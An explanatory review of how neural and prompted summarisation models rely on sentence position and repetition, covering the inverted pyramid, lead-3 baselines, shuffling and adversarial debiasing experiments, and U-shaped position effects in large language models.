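# Position and Repetition as Spurious Cues in Neural Summarisation

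## How summarisers choose content and when a cue is spurious

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to produce a short text that carries the most important information in a longer one. A neural summariser does this with a neural network, and like any summariser it must leave out most of the source. In the news dataset used in *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017), articles averaged 781 tokens (roughly, words) and summaries averaged 56. Ideally, a summariser chooses what to keep based on what the text reports. A good deal of evidence, though much debated, suggests that its choices also depend on where a piece of information appears in the text and how many times.

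### Extracts, abstracts and prompts

Nenkova and McKeown (2011), in *Automatic Summarization*, distinguish extractive summaries, which consist of sentences copied from the source, from abstractive summaries, which give the main information in the writer's own words. An abstractive summary may still reuse phrases from the source.

It is easy to see which content an extractive system chooses. In the usual formulation, described in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024), the system labels each sentence of the document 1 or 0, and the sentences labelled 1 make up the summary. Training such a system requires documents that already have the correct labels. These are very rare, so researchers derive the labels from a reference summary written by a person. An algorithm selects source sentences one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the word overlap with the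 reference, and stops when no remaining sentence improves it.

An abstractive system produces its summary word by word, with each word depending on the source and on the words before it. No label shows which source sentences it used, so researchers have to match each summary sentence to its likely sources afterwards, which is called source tracing. In practice, abstractive and extractive systems overlap. The abstractive model of See and colleagues copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human-written references.

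The designers of the earliest systems chose surface cues deliberately, so relying on those cues was not a hidden bias. Luhn's program of the 1950s scored sentences by the frequent words in them, and Edmundson later added other features, including a sentence's position in the article. Neural networks instead learn their cues from examples. Through the 2010s, researchers trained them on large collections of article and summary pairs. Later, they began to take networks already trained on large amounts of other text and continue the training on such pairs, which is called fine-tuning.

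The next approach was prompting, in which a large language model receives the article and an instruction, such as a request for a three-sentence summary, without training on that particular collection of summaries. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked people to compare prompted and fine-tuned summarisers on recent news. A majority of annotators ranked GPT-3's summary first (ties allowed) for 58% of CNN articles, against 36% for BRIO, a leading fine-tuned system. For BBC articles, GPT-3 scored 57% and the runner-up 30%. By 2026, Zhou, Wu and colleagues described large language models as the state of the art in *What Matters to an LLM?*.

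If a fine-tuned model favours the opening of an article, researchers can look for the reason in its training pairs. Goyal and colleagues, however, did not know exactly what data the GPT-3 model they tested was trained on, and they believed that its instruction training did not include the standard news summarisation datasets. A position bias in a prompted model may therefore need a different explanation from the same bias in a fine-tuned one.

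### Four datasets and a score

Most of the experiments in this field use a handful of datasets.

- CNN/DailyMail holds about 312,000 online news articles, each with a few bullet-point highlights that serve as the reference summary.
- XSum, which Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, introduced, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.
- SAMSum is the work of Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues (2019), in *SAMSum Corpus*: 16,369 chat conversations that linguists made up in the style of a messenger app, with short summaries.
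- Multi-News, from Fabbri, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-News*, has 56,216 examples, each with between two and ten news articles on one event and a single summary by a professional editor.

The standard score is ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a machine's summary and the reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both. Let P be the share of the machine's words that also occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that the machine's summary recovers. The usual figure is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), reported on a scale from 0 to 100.

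ROUGE does not measure meaning. See and colleagues describe an article on people-smuggling whose reference summary reads "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". The sentence "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a good summary, but it scores zero. False statements can also score well if they use the reference's words. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) read 200 summaries by abstractive models and found factual inconsistencies, which ROUGE does not check for, in 60 of them.

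ROUGE is a poor guide to content selection. Kryściński and colleagues had people rate the output of 13 systems for relevance, meaning the selection of important content. The correlation between those ratings and ROUGE never rose above 0.07 across the full set of systems, though it was about 0.3 when they compared rankings of systems instead of raw scores. Gliwa and colleagues found that model summaries of SAMSum dialogues had a higher average ROUGE-1 than model summaries of news (43.5 against 39.8) but much worse human ratings (−0.50 against 0.18, on a scale from −1 to 1). The GPT-3 summaries that readers liked best scored about seven ROUGE-L points below those from fine-tuned models.

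### Why the opening of a news article is hard to beat

Journalists learn to write news as an inverted pyramid, with the most newsworthy facts first, then the details, then the background. Kryściński and colleagues measured how closely CNN/DailyMail follows this pattern by asking annotators to mark the most important sentences in 100 articles. Nearly 60% of the marked material lay in the first third of the article, about 25% in the second and about 15% in the last.

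A very crude method, the lead-3 baseline, does well by copying only the first three sentences of an article. In tests by See and colleagues, it scored 40.34 on ROUGE-1, while their best model, a neural network with more than 21 million parameters, scored 39.53. Their model also did better when given only the first 400 tokens of each article than when given 800. Two years later, *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019) noted that lead-3 still beat many deep learning models. It proposed using this pattern to train a model without human-written summaries, by having it generate an article's first three sentences from the rest of the text.

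The lead-3 score only partly reflects where the important content lies. Three sentences are less than a tenth of an average article, and annotators marked plenty of content further down. See and colleagues suspected that part of the baseline's strength came from ROUGE. There are many reasonable ways to pick three or four highlights from 39 sentences, but the dataset records only one. A system that picks less obvious content will usually miss the recorded highlights, so a safe choice such as the opening scores better on average.

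The advantage also depends heavily on the dataset. Narayan and colleagues report that the opening sentences score 40.7 ROUGE-1 on DailyMail but only 16.3 on XSum. The XSum figure should be read with care, because BBC articles often begin with a one-sentence summary, which XSum's makers removed and used as the reference, so the baseline copies the text that came after it. Chats mostly lack the inverted pyramid structure, and on SAMSum the three longest messages made a slightly better summary (32.5) than the first three (31.4). Gliwa and colleagues had expected the first three to do worse than they did, because conversations open with greetings, but in their data the greetings often came with a question or news.

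### Content salience and saliency measures

Content salience is easy to confuse with a saliency measure. Content salience is how much a piece of information deserves a place in the summary, which depends on the text and its readers. A saliency measure scores how much each part of the input influenced the model's output, and researchers compute it from gradients, attention or deletions. The literature does not always use the terms this way. Goyal and colleagues, for example, write "saliency" for what a reference summary marks as important. If a summariser leaves out the most important fact in an article, that fact has high content salience but may have had almost no influence on the output.

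People often disagree about which content deserves a place in a summary. When Kryściński and colleagues asked five people to write summaries and mark the sentences they had used, three or more of them agreed on only 0.63 sentences per article, out of an average of 16.6. When the summary had to answer three given questions, agreement rose to 1.39 sentences. Which content deserves selection depends on the summary's purpose, which a bare request to summarise doesn't specify.

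One can measure which content a model selects without looking inside the network. Zhou and colleagues had each model write ten summaries of the same document, at target lengths from 10 to 100 words, and gave every word an inclusion rate, the share of the ten summaries that contained it. They then compared these rates with attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different parts of its input. The two measures agreed strongly on SAMSum but only weakly on CNN/DailyMail, so one should not be used as a substitute for the other.

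### Testing a cue by intervention

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) informally defines a spurious correlation in machine learning as a model's dependence on some aspect of the input that an analyst thinks should not matter. A summariser's use of position is therefore spurious if the analyst thinks position should not matter. The analyst can test for this dependence by changing that aspect of the input, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the output changes.

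Carried over to summarisation, the test has three parts. The cue changes. The information in the text, and the importance of that information, stay fixed. The selection changes all the same. If all three hold, the model relies on the cue and the cue is spurious. For position one can write the size of the effect as

Δ = P(fact in summary | fact placed first) − P(fact in summary | fact placed last)

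These are probabilities because a language model may summarise the same text differently on different runs. Inclusion rates estimate these probabilities. A Δ of zero means that moving the fact between those two places does not change the probability that the summary includes it.

A correlation between position and selection does not show that a summariser relies on position. Suppose a hundred local news reports each open with the main event, such as a bridge closure, and later mention that the council met on Tuesday. One program copies the first sentence of each report, and another picks the sentence whose event affects the most people. Both select the first sentence every time, so selection correlates perfectly with position for both. If the reports are reordered to open with the council meeting and end with the main event, the first program selects the meeting and the second still selects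 the main event. Only the first program relies on position, and testing both on more reports in the original order would not have revealed this difference.

A sentence's position in a news article correlates with its inclusion in the summary because both depend on the journalist's judgement of what matters. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives this kind of common factor as a condition for spurious correlations in general. Position is therefore good evidence of importance in ordinary news, but it does not make a sentence important.

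The absence of a correlation does not show that a feature has no effect, either. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that a feature can correlate with the right answer even when changing the feature would not change the answer, and can fail to correlate when changing it would. Fawkes (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proves a related result about models, that statistical independence between a feature and a model's predictions does not limit how far the model is from invariance to that feature. For example, a summariser might favour early sentences in news and late ones in chats. Over an even mix of the two, its selections might show no overall correlation with position, yet moving a sentence would change the summary in either kind of text.

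The test is hard to apply because it requires importance to stay fixed. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that in language tasks a feature more often does affect the right answer, so a model should not ignore it. This is sometimes true of position. In a chat, "let's make it seven instead" means something different after "shall we meet at six?" than before it, so a model can be right to change its summary when the two messages are swapped.

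Invariance tests are not enough, because a program that prints the same sentence for every input passes them all. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* therefore pairs them with sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should alter the answer. For a summariser, that could mean keeping an article's order but replacing its main event with something trivial, then checking whether the selected content changes.

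### Repetition in the source and in the summary

In work on summarisation, "repetition" usually means a fault in the output rather than a cue in the source. The early networks of See and colleagues tended to repeat phrases within a summary, and much of their paper is about a mechanism to stop this. *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers* (Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2022) looked at stock phrases that recur across summaries of different articles. It found that 96% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries generated by BART, a widely used fine-tuned model, shared a string of four or more words with another summary, compared with 69% of the human-written ones.

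The repetition effect is the change in a model's use of some content when that content appears more than once in the input. Multi-News contains many such repetitions. In one example from Fabbri and colleagues, two of three source articles state that Huawei's chief financial officer was arrested, and the third implies it. The intervention test applies as before, but how the repetition arises matters a great deal. Pasting a second copy of a sentence into an article adds no information, so it should not make the sentence more important. When three newsrooms each choose to report the same arrest, however, readers have some reason to think it matters.

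In at least one summariser, repetition in the source directly affects the output. The model of See and colleagues can copy words from the source, and its probability of copying a word is proportional to the sum of the attention weights on all its occurrences. If attention were spread evenly over an article, the model would be four times as likely to copy a name that occurs four times as a name that occurs once. Real attention is far from even, and training could increase or reduce this advantage.

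## The case that summarisers trained on news learned to follow position

*Earlier Isn't Always Better* (Jung, Kang et al., 2019) traces the use of position in summarisation back to 1969, when Edmundson proposed that important sentences tend to appear in particular places in a document. In 1997 Lin and Hovy published a method for finding those places from data. These researchers treated position as a useful clue, but it became a worry around 2018. Neural summarisers of news were then scoring only slightly higher than a summary made of the article's first three sentences, and researchers began to suspect that the networks had learned little more than to rely on the start of an article.

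### Training on shuffled documents

Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018) tested the suspicion in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*. They built extractive summarisers from an encoder, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and an extractor, which uses these numbers to give every sentence a probability of belonging in the summary. One of their three encoders averaged the vectors of the words in a sentence. The other two, a recurrent and a convolutional network, also accounted for word order. Two of the four extractors came from leading systems of the time and made each decision based partly on earlier ones. Kedzie et al. designed the other two, which were simpler and made each decision independently.

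They trained all twelve combinations on six collections, five times each. Three were news: CNN/DailyMail, the New York Times, and DUC, a small set from the summarisation competitions of 2001 and 2002. The others were personal stories from Reddit, transcripts of office meetings (the AMI corpus), and medical journal articles from PubMed, with each article's abstract as the reference summary.

The choice of design hardly mattered on news. The best and worst combinations on CNN/DailyMail were 0.56 ROUGE-2 points apart, and the encoder that ignores word order did as well as the others. When the team blanked out every noun in both training and testing, ROUGE-2 fell by only 0.1 on CNN/DailyMail, but by 1.7 on the meetings, nearly a third of the score. A system that loses almost nothing without nouns seems unlikely to be choosing by what the article reports, although the remaining words may have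 carried some of the same information.

Then they shuffled the sentences of every training document, trained one of their own extractors on the result, and tested it on documents in their normal order. Shuffling removes the connection between a sentence's position and its importance, so the extractor has to learn from something else. The last column of the table gives the score for using the document's opening, cut to the same length, as the summary.

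| ROUGE-2 recall | Trained in order | Trained on shuffled | Opening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 25.6 | 21.7 | 24.4 |
| New York Times | 35.7 | 25.6 | 32.3 |
| DUC | 22.8 | 21.2 | 21.5 |
| Reddit | 13.6 | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| AMI meetings | 5.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| PubMed | 17.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |

On all three news collections, the network trained on articles with their sentences shuffled did worse than simply using the article's opening as the summary. Shuffling made no significant difference on Reddit and significantly improved results on the meetings. Kedzie and colleagues concluded that on news "the models are not able to identify important information without position". Their extractor had no position feature, but it could still track position because a recurrent network reads sentences in sequence, and its internal state after one sentence differs from its state after twenty. Of the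 sentences it picked from CNN/DailyMail, 58% came from the opening, compared with 35.2% after shuffled training.

The Reddit result is weak evidence that position did not matter there, because the test set has only 48 stories and none of the differences between the twelve systems on it was significant. The PubMed result is hard to reconcile with the paper's headline claim that position bias "dominates the learning signal" for news but not for other domains. Shuffled training lowered the network's score by 16% on PubMed and 15% on CNN/DailyMail. The opening of a medical article makes a poor summary, so lead bias can hardly explain the PubMed loss. Perhaps the network had learned some other layout, such as conclusions near the end, or perhaps it depended on sentences being in a coherent order.

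### Whether lost coherence explains the drop

Shuffling a news article moves its opening, but it also separates pronouns from the names they stand for and consequences from their causes. Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* and designed distortions that damage position, coherence and context to different degrees.

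Most of their tests used BanditSum, an extractive system trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for summaries that score well on ROUGE. They used five versions of CNN/DailyMail: the original, one with each article's sentences shuffled, one with them in reverse order, one with a sentence from another article inserted at the very start, and one with such a sentence inserted at random among the first three places. They trained BanditSum on each version and tested each trained model on all five. The table leaves out the last version and gives the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

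| Trained on | Tested on original | Shuffled | Reversed | Foreign first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.85 | 26.18 | 20.71 | 31.71 |
| Shuffled | 30.88 | 29.70 | 29.79 | 29.97 |
| Reversed | 21.35 | 26.32 | 33.59 | 21.63 |
| Foreign first sentence | 33.21 | 26.07 | 20.70 | 33.41 |
| Lead-3 (no training) | 32.68 | 22.81 | 17.94 | 27.67 |

In the top row the model stays the same and only the test articles change, so this is an intervention on the input. Reversing the articles lowered BanditSum's score by 13.1 points, while shuffling them lowered it by 7.7. If BanditSum mainly needed coherence, shuffling should have hurt it more, because shuffling scatters neighbouring sentences and reversal keeps them together. Reversal also moves the opening as far from the start as possible. This is the best evidence in the paper that the system was following position.

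The model trained on reversed articles scored 33.59 on them, almost as much as the ordinary model on ordinary articles. It did far worse on articles in normal order because it had learned to pick sentences from the end. BanditSum's encoder reads a document in both directions, so reversing the sentences mostly swaps the two readings and preserves the context. The 33.59 therefore doesn't prove that coherence is worthless.

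Putting a sentence from another story first leaves the rest of the article almost unchanged. Lead-3 loses 5.0 points because a third of its summary is now about the other story. BanditSum loses 2.1, so it must often have avoided the foreign sentence. Although the first three sentences supplied over 68% of BanditSum's selections, it was not simply copying them.

Grenander and colleagues conclude that the drops come mainly from the missing position cues. That seems right for news, but they ran no tests on PubMed, so the loss there remains unexplained.

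The model trained on shuffled articles scored about 30 whatever order the test articles were in. It trailed the model trained on ordinary articles by three points on ordinary articles, but beat it by 3.5 points on shuffled ones and by 9 on reversed ones. The same network could therefore learn more about content than it did when position was available as a cue. Kedzie and colleagues had already complained that lead bias inhibits the learning of content selection.

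### Which kinds of text reward the opening

A network can only learn lead bias from data that has it. In the same year, Kryściński and colleagues listed overfitting to "layout biases" among the main faults of summarisation research, and warned that tricks based on the inverted pyramid would not work for books or legal documents. Jung and colleagues measured how far the bias extends across nine datasets.

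For each document, they first found the oracle, the set of source sentences that together best match the reference summary. They then used simple rules to pick the same number of sentences and counted how many oracle sentences each rule found. The position rule takes the first sentences. The diversity rule represents each sentence as a point in a space where similar sentences lie close together, and takes the points on the outer edge. The importance rule takes the sentences most similar, on average, to all the others, assuming that content that recurs in a document is important.

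In Newsroom, a large news collection, the first sentences included 37.8% of the oracle, against 9.0% for randomly chosen sentences. The figures for CNN/DailyMail were 30.7% and 14.6%. For Reddit they were 19.9% and 11.3%, which is another reason not to read too much into the Reddit shuffling result. The opening was hardly better than chance on PubMed (13.8% against 13.0%) and XSum (8.7% against 8.4%), and the importance rule did better than position on both. For film scripts, the last sentences made slightly better summaries than the first.

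None of these rules measures content salience, and the importance rule relies on a surface feature as much as the position rule does. Together, the three rules missed 49% of the oracle sentences even in the news articles of CNN/DailyMail, and 94% in the meetings.

Jung and colleagues also compared the output of existing systems with the output of each rule, using ROUGE to measure their similarity. On CNN/DailyMail, Cheng and Lapata's extractor, which Kedzie and colleagues had also tested, scored 86 against the position rule, 29 against the diversity rule and 31 against the importance rule. Its score against the position rule was only 25 on XSum and 19 on the meetings. A preference that changes this much between collections must come largely from the data rather than the design. Abstractive systems resembled the opening less, but *StructSum* (2020) found that an abstractive network of the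 kind introduced by See and colleagues copied heavily from the first five sentences of news articles.

However, resemblance to an article's opening is weak evidence that a system learned to follow position, because a system can also select the opening for being central to the article. LexRank, an older method that ranks sentences by their similarity to one another and doesn't learn from reference summaries, scored 71 for resemblance to the opening of CNN/DailyMail articles. The case that neural extractors followed position rests on experiments in which researchers moved the sentences.

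### Training the preference away

If summarisers rely on position at the expense of content, suppressing position should make them better at selecting by content. Grenander and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In one, multi-stage training, the system makes two passes over the data with shuffled articles and then two with the originals, in the hope that it learns about meaning first and position later. This had almost no effect. BanditSum's ROUGE-1 stayed at 41.68, and the share of its selections that matched lead-3 rose slightly, from 69.9% to 70.8%. Training on the ordered articles seems to have overridden whatever the system learned from the shuffled ones.

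Their other method was an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty during training. BanditSum tended to finish training with every sentence scored close to 1 or close to 0, which leaves it little reason to try sentences further down. The penalty pulls its scores towards an estimate of what each sentence is worth:

P(i) = r(i) / (r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n))

Here r(i) is the average ROUGE score of sentence i against the reference summary, and n is the number of sentences in the article. The penalty grows as the system's scores, rescaled to add up to one, move away from P. With this penalty, the overlap with lead-3 fell to 65.1% and average ROUGE rose by 0.15, a small but statistically significant gain.

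To see where the gain came from, the team selected the 100 test articles whose best summary sentences come earliest, the 100 where they come latest, and 100 in the middle. On the late articles, the auxiliary loss raised BanditSum's score from 21.63 to 21.96, while the oracle scored 42.21. BanditSum scored 22.12 with a cruder penalty that discouraged confident scores without indicating which sentences were good. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from making the model less certain rather than better at identifying important content.

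Xing, Xiao and Carenini (2021), in *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning*, targeted the summariser's reliance on position inside the network. Their summariser is a Transformer, which, unlike a recurrent network, has no information about order unless its designers supply it. For each sentence, it receives the average of the word vectors plus a code for the sentence's position.

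1. Train the summariser on CNN/DailyMail in the usual way.
2. Freeze it, and train a second, small network to guess which tenth of the article a sentence comes from. The small network sees only the summariser's internal representation of the sentence, so its success shows how much information about position that representation holds.
3. Freeze the small network and resume training the summariser with two aims: to select the right sentences, and to push the small network's guesses towards one in ten for every tenth. The combined loss is L = 0.9 × L(selection) + 0.1 × L(position).
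4. Start a new small network and repeat. In each later round, training draws at random on all the small networks so far.

The fourth step is there because, when Xing and colleagues kept reusing the same small network as the opponent, the information about position stayed just as strong in the summariser but took another form.

They tested the resulting model on CNN/DailyMail and, without further training, on XSum, where an article's opening is a much poorer guide to its summary. They also trained one version without position codes and another with only position codes. The figures are again averages of the three ROUGE scores.

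| Trained on CNN/DailyMail | Tested on CNN/DailyMail | Tested on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Words and position | 32.27 | 10.32 |
| Position only | 31.29 | 9.91 |
| Words only | 29.24 | 11.42 |
| Shuffled articles first, then originals | 32.27 | 10.47 |
| Adversarial training | 32.18 | 10.61 |

The position-only version uses none of the article's words, yet on CNN/DailyMail it scores only about 1.0 point below the full system. Removing position and keeping the words lowers the score by more, about 3.0 points. On XSum, however, the version without position does best.

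Adversarial training loses 0.09 on CNN/DailyMail and gains 0.29 on XSum, roughly a quarter of the gain there from removing position altogether. Xing and colleagues present it as a balance for mixed collections of news, and it works as one, but it does not make the summariser good at identifying important content. On CNN/DailyMail, it gains 0.2 on articles with late summary sentences and loses 1.6 on those with early ones. Lead bias is also unusually harmful on XSum, because its articles lack their introductory sentences.

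In *Conditional Neural Generation using Sub-Aspect Functions for Extractive News Summarization*, Liu, Shi and Chen (2020) labelled training summaries by whether they fitted the position, diversity or importance rule of Jung and colleagues. They gave these labels to the network as three switches, so the user can turn position off at test time. The network was built on BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text, so it started with better information about meaning than the earlier systems had.

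Shuffling the sentences in the test articles lowered the position-only setting's ROUGE-1 score by 9.9 points and an ordinary BERT summariser's by 6.5, but the importance and diversity settings lost under 3. The importance setting scored 34.8 on the AMI meetings, which it had never trained on, while the ordinary summariser scored 26.9.

Liu and colleagues also asked five people to name the best and worst of six summaries for each of 50 news articles. On a scale from −1 to 1, the setting with importance and diversity on and position off scored 0.035, about the same as the ordinary BERT summariser's 0.033, although its ROUGE-1 was 5.6 points lower. The position-only setting had the lowest rating, −0.071, despite a higher ROUGE-1 than the setting with importance and diversity on. The ranking is shaky because the gaps are small and the sample was only 50 articles. But it suggests that ROUGE favours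 the opening of an article more than readers do, and so overstates how much worse summaries get when a model doesn't use position.

### The opening as a free training target

*Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) divides work on lead bias into attempts to counter it and attempts to exploit it. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2019) exploit it in *Make Lead Bias in Your Favor*, also published as *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization*. They trained a model to write an article's first three sentences from the rest, using those sentences in place of a human-written summary.

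From three years of online news, they kept only articles in which at least 65% of the content words in the first three sentences also appeared in the rest of the article. This filter alone removed 83% of the collection. Combined with limits on length and a rule against openings that recur word for word, it removed about 95% and left 21.4 million articles. They used these to continue training two general language models, BART and T5, and tested both on news collections without giving them any human-written summaries to learn from.

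After this training, BART's ROUGE-1 rose from 32.8 to 40.5 on CNN/DailyMail, level with lead-3, and from 19.3 to 26.2 on XSum, where the article's opening scores 16.3. T5, however, lost 1.2 points on CNN/DailyMail. In a human evaluation on XSum, raters gave BART's summaries 3.33 out of 5 for relevance before the training and 4.25 after it. They gave the article's opening 3.17.

Such training need not make lead bias worse. The opening is missing from the input, so copying the first sentences that remain will usually fail, and the model has to draw on the whole text. On XSum, the trained BART shared fewer phrases with the article's first sentence than the original BART did. BanditSum used position to decide where to pick sentences, whereas Zhu and colleagues used it to decide what a good summary looks like. Their method uses the inverted pyramid convention without teaching the model to rely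 on it when reading.

### When position was a shortcut

When the input is ordinary news reports, following position is mostly knowledge of the genre. Kryściński and colleagues' human annotators also found most of the important content early, so the pattern is not just a product of ROUGE. Xing and colleagues themselves see nothing wrong with learning such a bias if the documents to be summarised share it. The training labels did exaggerate the bias somewhat. When Liu and colleagues matched source sentences to reference summaries by meaning instead of shared words, the labels favoured the opening less. People could also answer more questions about the reference summary from the sentences chosen this way (72% against 54% on names and events).

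Following position is a shortcut that fails when an article does not open with its main points, which happens in news too. Grenander and colleagues give the example of an article about an Indiana pizzeria that closed after its owners said they would not cater a same-sex wedding and received an online threat. The article opens with rhetorical questions about standing up for one's beliefs, and lead-3 copies them without mentioning the pizzeria. In their test set, articles with early summary sentences tended to be about British politics, and those with late ones about football. A summariser that had learned the genre well would select sentences from the opening of the first kind and from further down in the second, but BanditSum scored only about half as much as the oracle on articles with late summary sentences.

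The habit of following position transfers badly outside news. *A Closer Look at Data Bias in Neural Extractive Summarization Models* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that an extractor trained on CNN/DailyMail scored 11.6 ROUGE-2 on PubMed, while one trained on a different collection of scientific papers scored 16.2, nearly as much as one trained on PubMed itself (16.5). By the paper's measures, PubMed is closer to the other scientific collection in where the summary sentences appear, but closer to CNN/DailyMail in the common phrases those sentences contain. Position may therefore explain the better transfer, which shared wording, measured this way, does not.

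Attempts to remove the position cue suggest, however, that it was only part of the problem. Removing it raised scores by a few tenths of a point on articles whose important content came late, where the gap to the oracle was about twenty points. Relying on position had kept these early networks from learning some things about content, but they had little else to use without it. The skew towards early sentences also persisted in much more capable models. *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation* (2023) found that the sentences ChatGPT extracted from CNN/DailyMail articles came from earlier in the text than the oracle's.

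## The case that prompted language models favour some positions

Training on news can explain why a summariser favours the opening of an article. That explanation may not apply to a prompted language model, which can receive a court ruling or a stack of research abstracts with only an instruction to summarise them. Yet researchers report that these models also favour some positions, including the end. When performance is plotted against position, it is often high at the start, lowest somewhere in the middle and higher again at the end, so researchers call the pattern U-shaped. The inverted pyramid of news writing might explain the high start, but not the rise at the end.

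### A pattern from question answering

The U shape first attracted wide attention in question answering. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position in the list. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost more than 20 points of accuracy between its best and worst positions. At its worst, with 20 or 30 passages, it scored below the 56.1% it reached from memory with no passages. The other main models were Claude 1.3, MPT-30B and LongChat-13B. All of these models are now more than three years old. The pattern was not universal even then, since Claude 1.3 could look up an entry in a list of random identifiers almost perfectly wherever the entry stood.

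The order of the passages doesn't affect the right answer, so a model whose answer changes with the order is relying on a spurious cue. Summarisation is harder to test because researchers first have to trace each summary back to its source.

### Matching summaries to their sources

An early attempt came from Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, which appeared in its final form in 2024. They tested Flan-UL2, two sizes of Llama 2, Xgen-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, in versions released between early 2023 and January 2024. The ten datasets included news, chats, scientific papers, government reports and television scripts. Their first method was simple:

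1. List every distinct pair of adjacent words in the summary.
2. Find all the places in the source where each pair occurs.
3. Divide the source into 20 bins with the same number of words, and count the share of matches in each bin.

They did the same for the reference summaries. On most datasets the references drew more on the opening, but the models did so more strongly. In 51 of 55 combinations of model and dataset, the two distributions differed by more than chance would explain. *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra, 2024) and a later benchmark, PoSum-Bench, also test prompted models for lead bias.

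Counting word pairs can mislead on long documents, because several of these models could read only a few thousand tokens and could not have drawn on the rest of the source. Ravaut and colleagues ran a second analysis, limited to the text each model could read. They matched summaries to source sentences by word overlap and divided those sentences into ten bins by position. The first and last tenths supplied far more than their share, and on medical papers and television scripts every model they tested showed a clear U shape. Because the models could read different amounts of text, the last tenth was a different passage for different models, and it seems unlikely that each of those passages was unusually important. However, word overlap is a crude way to trace sources, and later work with better tracing has challenged results of this kind.

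To test position directly, Ravaut and colleagues used inputs made of several documents, which they could reorder without breaking up any text. They took examples containing five news articles from Multi-News and seven research abstracts from the Multi-XScience dataset. In each example, they kept one relevant document, replaced the others with documents from an unrelated example, and told the model to summarise only the document labelled as relevant. Performance dropped noticeably when that document was neither first nor last. Flan-UL2 did best with the document at the end, Xgen-7B and Mistral-7B did best with it at the beginning, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did well with either. GPT-3.5's summaries stayed coherent wherever the document was, but they were less informative and less well supported by the document when it was in the middle.

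This task resembles question answering more than ordinary summarisation, because the label tells the model which document matters. The results show that the models had trouble using a document in the middle, which is different from treating its content as less important.

In a reverse experiment, Ravaut and colleagues kept the first and last documents and replaced everything between them with random ones. Llama-2-13B retained 98% of its performance on Multi-XScience, and the team concluded that models "largely ignore the middle". Their control condition, which left the middle empty, makes this doubtful. On Multi-News, Mistral-7B scored as well on average with only the first and last articles as with all five, but only 80% as well with random articles in between. If it had ignored the middle, the random articles could not have lowered its score. The other four models also did worse on Multi-News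 with random articles in the middle than with nothing there.

They also tried two remedies on 225 long documents whose important content, judged by the reference summary, begins at least 1,200 words in. One summarised blocks of 1,500 words separately and then summarised the summaries. The other updated a running summary block by block. Both improved Mistral-7B's scores significantly and worked well on scientific papers, but seemed to harm summaries in the other domains. For GPT-3.5, a one-sentence instruction to pay attention to the middle worked better than either.

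### Faithfulness by position

A summary can include content from the middle of its source and still misstate it. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) studied faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what a summary states. They needed an automatic judge, so they first tested candidates on eight datasets of summaries that people had already assessed for faithfulness. Two datasets covered news, three covered scientific papers, and one each covered meetings, government reports and short stories.

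The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50. GPT-4o averaged 64.1 when it read the whole source. MiniCheck, a smaller model built for checking facts, averaged 63.3 when it compared each summary sentence with each document separately and kept the highest score. Neither is far above guessing, which weakens all the later findings that rely on these judges.

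GPT-4o's verdicts also depended on order. For five of the datasets, Wan and colleagues rearranged the documents so that those most similar to the summary came first, in the middle or last, which did not change the correct verdict. On MultiNews, GPT-4o scored 52.2 with the original order and 60.0 with the most similar documents first. Averaged over the five datasets, it scored 63.3 with those documents first, 61.7 with them in the middle and 63.1 with them last. The dip in the middle is small, but when a language model judges how position affects summaries, as GPT-3.5 did in some of the tests by Ravaut and colleagues, part of the effect may come from the judge. Wan and colleagues recommend comparing the summary with one document at a time, which makes the order irrelevant, and they used MiniCheck this way for their main analysis.

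That analysis covered six datasets. The summarisers were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o (the October 2024 version), two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Mixtral. For SummHay, where each input has 100 documents totalling about 88,000 words, the team reused existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They matched each summary sentence to the document that best supported it and measured how well that document supported it. Without this matching, a five-sentence summary of five documents, with each sentence true to a different document, would seem only 20% faithful to each.

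On ArXiv, PubMed and MultiNews, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last. On Multi-XScience, whose inputs are short, the pattern looked more like plain lead bias. On SummHay, GPT-4o and Claude did worse in the middle, while Gemini did better there.

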